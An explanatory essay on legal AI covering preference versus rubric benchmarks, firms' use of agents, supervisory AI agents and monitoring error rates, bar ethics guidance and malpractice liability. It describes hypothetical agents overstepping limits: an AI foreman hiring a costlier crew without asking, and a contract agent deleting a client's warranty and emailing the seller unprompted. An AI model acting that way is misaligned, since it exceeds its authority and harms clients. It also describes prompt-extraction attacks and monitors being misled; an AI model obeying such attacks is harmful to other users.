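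The study appears to be *Human-Machine Legal Preference Benchmarking* (Ma and Ranjan, 2025), a four-page pilot from a conference on AI and law. Its public listing has no abstract, and no figures from it seem to have appeared elsewhere, so Ma's preview is not evidence that any of the three groups won.

One difficulty with preferences is that lawyers may prefer different things. The 12 attorneys who reviewed a dozen contracts for Ma and Nyarko agreed that all the contracts were bad but disagreed about why. This was probably the small pilot in Ma, Waldon and Nyarko's *Conceptual Questions in Developing Expert-Annotated Data* (2023), in which highly trained experts varied widely in how they judged the coherence of whole contracts.

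*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared preferences with the main alternative, a rubric, which lists what earns or loses an answer marks. Ma and Nyarko are co-authors, as is an employee of Harvey, which supplied 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, the benchmark Ma had criticised. The team told Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write answers at three levels of quality. 51 lawyers scored the answers to some tasks with Harvey's rubrics and chose the better of two answers for other tasks.

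| | Choosing between two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead (chance is 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order (1 is a perfect match) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations are so far apart partly because they are based on the pooled judgments of many lawyers on each task, which cancels out much of the individual error. A single lawyer's choice is much less reliable.

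Length is a bigger problem, because the better answers tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applied to all the choices, the 66.9% would fall to roughly 56%, close to the figure for rubrics. Some of the extra length may make the answers better, since a careful lawyer covers more exceptions, but a busy partner may not want to read them all.

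Grading with rubrics can also go wrong. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a Polish study in which an AI grader had both the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while human examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. But the review also notes that a preference alone doesn't explain why one answer is better, or give a grade that still holds when the answer is compared with different ones. A firm could use preferences to choose a tool and rubrics to find out what it gets wrong.

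Nyarko's study, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), also measured preferences. Contract law professors chose the AI answer about three times out of four. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.06% of their peers' answers. The AI advantage was about as large for hypothetical cases and policy questions as for recall questions. Longer answers won more often here too, but length and other measurable features of style explained only part of the result.

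Gemini 2.5 Pro won about 60% of its direct comparisons with the other AI system, even though that system could consult the casebook the professors taught from. Access to the right source evidently does not guarantee a better explanation.

When two professors compared the same pair of answers, they agreed on which was better about 65% to 77% of the time, depending on the type of question. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer agreed with the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. Together with the results from the 12 attorneys, this suggests that lawyers agree more about whether work is good than about what makes it good. That level of agreement is enough to rank tools, but an agent needs the reasons behind the judgments to improve the next contract.

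Ma co-wrote the contracts pilot, the blind ranking and JudgmentBench, but not the professors' study. None of the four studies is known to have tested agents, since the experts judged finished documents and answers, not how a system chose its steps. Testing agents requires an environment for them to work in. *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes one that Harvey released in August, an invented law firm with 9,288 files from 266 client matters. Agents have to search the files to complete 250 tasks, but they do not play the firm's lawyers, as they do in Ma's simulated firm. An LLM grades the results using rubrics, so the Polish study is a reason to have lawyers check some of the grades.

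### What firms delegated in 2026

Crosby, the contract review company, comes close to Ma's division of labor, since it keeps to simple deals and has lawyers check the output. Its plan to predict both sides' moves would have LLMs do a kind of role play that Ma thinks they do well. However, the account from Stanford Law School relies on Crosby's chief executive and includes no error rate. A review that takes under an hour is useful only if it finds the problems a slower one would.

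According to Bajina, an April 2026 report by the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, found no evidence that lawyers there were using agentic AI in practice. Tombs (2026) adds that most of what vendors call agentic is generative AI that works within a set structure under a lawyer's supervision, on tasks such as document review, contract analysis and drafting. The report calls the marketing a "press release circus".

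Surveys by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, give a different picture. *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal* (Warren, 2026) reports that just under 20% of firms were using agentic systems and half were planning or considering their use. *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI* (Furman) puts use at 15% across all organisations in the company's 2026 survey, which also covered tax firms and governments.

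Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. The Law Society's *The future of agentic AI in legal practice* reserves the term for systems that set goals and carry out strategies without needing human instruction. Ma defines agents as pursuing goals that someone has specified. An agent that a lawyer tells to get a contract ready for signing would therefore meet her definition but not the Law Society's. Firms that answer a survey can also use their own definitions.

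Under either definition, firms mostly use LLMs for more routine work than Ma has in mind. In 2024 she complained that firms had confined the technology to "high volume-low sophistication tasks", and she would give LLMs more of the strategy. The studies of legal work offer little evidence on how well they would do it. JudgmentBench classes only one of its 30 tasks as negotiation strategy, and that task was to explain when some warrants expire.

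## How agents are supervised and who answers for them

Before she turned to legal AI, Ma worked on self-driving cars in the Canadian government. She told Josef that once people there realized a perfect car was unachievable, they looked for the best alarm system and "the best escalation pathway", the route for passing a problem from the machine to a person. She wants the same for legal AI. Nobody can eliminate all the risk, so the system has to signal when a human should take over.

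The job also taught her that whether a safety device works depends on where people use it. She told Seyfarth that California put small reflectors between lanes so that self-driving cars could detect them, but that heavy Canadian snow would bury the reflectors. An alarm for lawyers also has to suit the conditions in a law firm. One that works well in a demonstration may fail when it goes off repeatedly on the evening before a deal closes.

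Legal work is easier to supervise than driving in one respect. An email to the other side can usually wait until morning, so an alarm on a legal agent can hold an action until someone reviews it, whereas a car on a motorway can't safely stop while its driver becomes alert. But a lawyer may have to read the whole file to understand the situation, while a driver only has to look at the road.

### One question through the case study

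In *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI* (January 2024), Ma and Nay used the analogy to design a supervisory AI agent. They wrote that successful oversight often has three parts: continuous automated monitoring, an alert, and guidelines for how a person verifies what was flagged. The agent does the monitoring, raises the alert and leaves the decision to a human expert.

Their case study is a chatbot that answers questions about one area of regulation. Suppose the area is data protection, and the office manager of the company buying the payroll software asks how soon it must report a leak of staff data. One supervisory agent predicts whether the question falls within the chatbot's area. Others look for malicious attacks and personal data. They find nothing wrong, so the manager gets the chatbot's answer, labelled as written by an AI.

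The manager then asks whether the company can dismiss the employee who caused the leak. This question concerns employment law, so the system sends it and the chatbot's answer to a lawyer for review. If the lawyer writes a reply, a label shows that a human wrote it.

Next, the manager pastes in the employee's name and medical history. The system ends the session if the supervisory agent is at least moderately confident that the input may include personal data. It also ends the session if someone appears to be attacking it, for example by telling the chatbot to ignore its rules and reveal other users' questions.

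Ending the session makes sense when the user is an attacker, but it leaves the manager, who asked an honest question, with no answer and no lawyer to ask. It would be better to remove the personal details and refer the question to a lawyer.

The labels are still relevant. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed advisory opinion that would have lawyers make sure clients know when they are communicating with an AI program.

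The main gap is that none of these checks tests whether an answer is correct. If the deadline for reporting the leak is 72 hours and the chatbot answers 30 days, the question still passes because it is in scope, contains no personal data and is not an attack. The user then receives the wrong answer, labelled as AI-generated. Ma and Nay suggest that supervisory agents could check proposed content and actions against regulations, which might catch this error, but they do not demonstrate it in their case study.

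### The code of conduct officer

In July 2024, Ma and Hutcheson's *Supervisory AI Agents for Legal Professional Rules of Conduct* presented an "AI Professional Code of Conduct Officer", a prototype that monitors the lawyer rather than the client. It uses a small model that runs locally, presumably so that it can check confidential documents without sending them to another company.

The model checks text for apparent breaches of confidentiality, of attorney-client privilege (which protects communications between lawyers and their clients) or of the client's consent. If it finds one, it is designed to stop the text from reaching the firm's generative AI tool and refer it to a lawyer for review. The client sets preferences about where its data may go and how the lawyer may use generative AI.

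For example, a client might allow AI for research but not drafting, and forbid the firm from sending the client's documents to outside systems. If a lawyer pastes the client's contract into an outside chatbot and asks for a new liability clause, the officer should hold the text and flag both problems.

The prototype takes its rules from the State Bar of California's November 2023 *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Some of these rules can be checked automatically. For example, lawyers must remove details that could identify a client, and software can search for names and addresses. Lawyers must also keep confidential information out of tools without adequate security, but the text of a prompt does not show how secure the tool is, so someone has to give the officer a list of the tools the firm has approved. A warning against relying too much on AI is harder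 still to check, because the officer cannot observe how carefully a lawyer reads the output.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced the 2023 version in May 2026. It allows a lawyer to put confidential information into a riskier tool if the client gives informed consent, so an officer still enforcing the 2023 text could block work that the client has approved. The new version also strengthens the case for the prototype's client preferences, because it requires a lawyer to follow a client's instructions on AI, while the 2023 version said a lawyer "should review" them.

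The prototype appeared publicly in a demo video. Ma and Hutcheson hoped to release it as open source soon afterwards and considered a browser plug-in that would cover tools outside the firm's own platform. No release or test results appear to have followed. A release would have fitted Ma's usual practice, since she told Seyfarth that her team requires one open version of the tools it builds with law firms.

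*Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law* (O'Grady and O'Grady, 2025) proposes an agent that acts as a firm's ethics counsel. It would answer lawyers' questions and offer timely reminders, partly to counter motivated reasoning, the habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. Reminding lawyers interrupts them less than blocking their actions, but a lawyer under pressure can ignore a reminder.

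### When the supervisor is wrong

Neither of Ma's papers gives an error rate, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. This is a common problem in legal AI. Daniel Ho and Julian Nyarko told Stanford Law School that the profession largely doesn't know how well its AI tools work, because firms invest in tools that no independent party has reviewed.

The rates matter because real breaches are probably rare. Suppose a firm's lawyers send 10,000 prompts a month and 50 of them contain a breach. The table compares two settings of an imaginary supervisor, assuming that a lawyer spends two minutes on each alert.

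| | Flags less | Flags more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of breaches it catches | 90% | 98% |
| Share of harmless prompts it flags | 2% | 8% |
| Breaches missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 199 | 796 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 18% | 6% |
| Lawyers' time per month | 8 hours | 28 hours |

The second setting catches four more breaches but takes about 20 more hours of work. The extra work could be worthwhile if one of those breaches would have revealed a client's plan to buy a competitor, because nobody can undo that disclosure, while a false alarm wastes only a little time.

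But this assumes that lawyers keep reading the alerts. When 94% of them are false, many lawyers will start dismissing them unread. If they let a third of the real breaches through this way, the second setting stops only about 33 of the 50, fewer than the 45 that the first would stop if lawyers read every alert. Others may avoid the alerts by using a chatbot on their phone.

Ma and Nay cite a study in which sound alarms were relatively effective at getting inattentive drivers to pay attention again. This is weak evidence about lawyers, who would see many more alerts and have to think about each one.

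The supervisor may also make the same mistakes as the system it supervises. If both run on similar LLMs, wording that misleads one could mislead the other, and an attacker could write instructions aimed at both. Ma's division of labor among machines suggests a partial remedy, which is to have rule-based software do simple checks, such as searching for the names of the firm's clients.

John Nay also has a financial interest in the idea, as the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for regulatory compliance. The byline discloses this position, and the paper cites the company's platform as an example of what narrow agents can do. Norm Ai republished the paper on its own site as *A Supervisory AI Agents Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI*, and later formed a research partnership with CodeX. *Norm Ai Partners With Stanford CodeX On Agentic AI Governance* quotes Nay as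 saying that companies will need compliance agents to supervise their business agents, and reports that Norm Ai had recently raised $48 million. Nay's financial interest doesn't make the design bad, but it is a good reason to want error rates measured by someone who doesn't sell these agents.

### Existing duties and limits set in advance

Ma and Nay draw on a report by an MIT task force, which found that lawyers' existing responsibilities largely cover generative AI. They do not ask for new ethics rules, but they find that lawyers lack a way to carry out the duties they already have. A lawyer who knows that client information is confidential can still paste it into the wrong window.

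The American Bar Association (ABA), whose Model Rules are the basis for most states' ethics rules, took a similar approach in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. A guide by the legal AI company Vaquill AI, *ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024)*, explains that the opinion applies existing duties such as competence, confidentiality and supervision to generative AI. Firm managers must set clear policies on its use, and lawyers' supervisory duties extend to outside AI providers.

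Under the opinion, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a contract-summarizing tool on a small set of documents and found it accurate may not need to read every document in the full set. But the lawyer remains "fully responsible for the work" whatever level of review they choose.

This works well when a lawyer can read the output before it affects anyone. It works less well for an agent that can send an email or file a document, because checking the output afterwards may be too late. Meyers and Adler (2026) argue in *Who supervises the system?* that lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions", which the Model Rules do not directly address.

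Several writers therefore want firms to limit an agent before it acts. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, propose defining its authority in advance and explicitly dividing responsibility among the parties. They also argue that human oversight is meaningful only if the person overseeing the agent has the information, authority and time to stop a harmful action.

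The National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article by the legal software company Filevine, uses a building site to illustrate the problem. An AI foreman, told to pour the foundation by Friday, learns that the concrete truck can't come until Monday. Without asking, it hires another crew at a 50% premium. The instruction was reasonable, but nobody had set a spending limit.

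Filevine would let agents sort documents and schedule meetings freely, have lawyers verify drafts, and bar agents from handling final settlement negotiations alone. A person would have to click to release any email to a client, a court or the other side. Filevine also claims that under Opinion 512 a lawyer who can't explain how a tool reached its output can't meaningfully supervise it. But the opinion's competence standard requires only a "reasonable understanding" of what the tool can and cannot do.

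In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026) doubts that checking an agent's work can be effective under California's draft rules. A lawyer who reviews only the final document may miss an error in the agent's earlier steps, but reviewing every step means redoing the work and gaining nothing from the agent. Stephens works for a legal services company and was criticizing an early draft. The State Bar of California's later *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) call for professional judgment about all aspects of using the technology. This standard is more flexible but still doesn't specify which steps to check.

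Limits on actions avoid much of this dilemma, because a lawyer can let the agent research and draft freely and concentrate on the few points where something leaves the firm. A limit also has no error rate like those in the table, because if an agent has no permission to send email, no supervisor has to catch a bad one in time. Ma's designs already include some hard stops, such as ending chat sessions and holding back text, but these depend on an AI detecting the problem first. For sending and filing, a fixed limit seems the better first defence, with a supervisory agent as an extra check on what the lawyer is about to approve.

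California's 2026 guidance says lawyers must not let an agent send client information outside the firm on its own without safeguards and human review, or let AI file court documents on its own. More autonomous systems require more oversight. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved in October, include a separate guideline on agents and systems authorized to act.

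Florida's proposal goes further. According to Robert, AI agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. As of December 3, a bar committee was due to vote on the proposal the following week, and a final vote was likely in the spring.

### An agent that gives away a warranty

Suppose the lawyer for the company buying the payroll software gives an agent access to email and tells it to get the agreement ready to sign. To close the deal quickly, the agent deletes the seller's warranty that the software will calculate taxes correctly. It emails the new draft to the seller, who accepts. The lawyer skims the final version and the client signs it. A year later, wrong tax calculations have cost the client $200,000, and the client has no claim under the deleted warranty.

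If the lawyer had noticed before the signing, they could probably have put the warranty back, since a draft does not usually bind the parties to a deal like this. But the seller would have learned that the buyer might do without it.

The bar would consider whether the lawyer met their professional duty to understand the agent, supervise it and keep the client informed. It could discipline the lawyer even if the client had lost nothing, but discipline would not normally repay a client's loss. In California, letting the agent send the draft without human review would conflict with the State Bar's 2026 guidance, which is not itself a rule but explains how the State Bar thinks the rules apply.

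The client would probably sue the firm for malpractice over that, and would generally have to show that the firm's work fell below the standard of a reasonably careful lawyer and caused the loss. ACEDS's *Agentic AI Liability* warns that an agent reviewing a contract might propose changes to the other side without explicit instructions, and says firms remain as responsible for what agents do as for human mistakes.

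The firm's better argument would be about causation. If the seller would never have agreed to the warranty, and the client would have signed without it, the agent's concession cost the client little. ACEDS also reports that some malpractice insurers are excluding or limiting cover for more autonomous uses of AI, so a firm that loses the case might have to pay the damages itself.

The firm could then try to recover the money from the agent's vendor. It would have a good case if it had turned off the agent's access to email and the agent sent the draft anyway, but a much weaker one if the lawyer had turned that access on. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes a new California law that prevents developers from arguing in civil cases that the AI system is responsible for the harm, though this does not prove that the vendor was at fault.

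The contract may also limit what the vendor owes. If the firm pays $2,000 a month for the agent and the contract caps the vendor's liability at three months' fees, the firm can recover at most $6,000 of the $200,000. According to ACEDS, some firms now negotiate for audit rights over the software, help with tracing errors, and shared responsibility before they start using an agent.

Ma's two papers on supervision address the lawyer's professional duty and how to carry it out. They do not discuss when a firm must compensate a client or how a firm and a vendor should divide the cost.

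Her prototype might not have caught this mistake either. Deleting a warranty doesn't reveal a secret or break a regulation, so a supervisor that checks for breaches of confidentiality, privilege or consent could let the draft through, unless the client had forbidden this use of AI. To catch the deletion, someone would first have to write down that the client wanted to keep the warranty, and the supervisor would then have to compare each outgoing draft with the client's recorded wishes.
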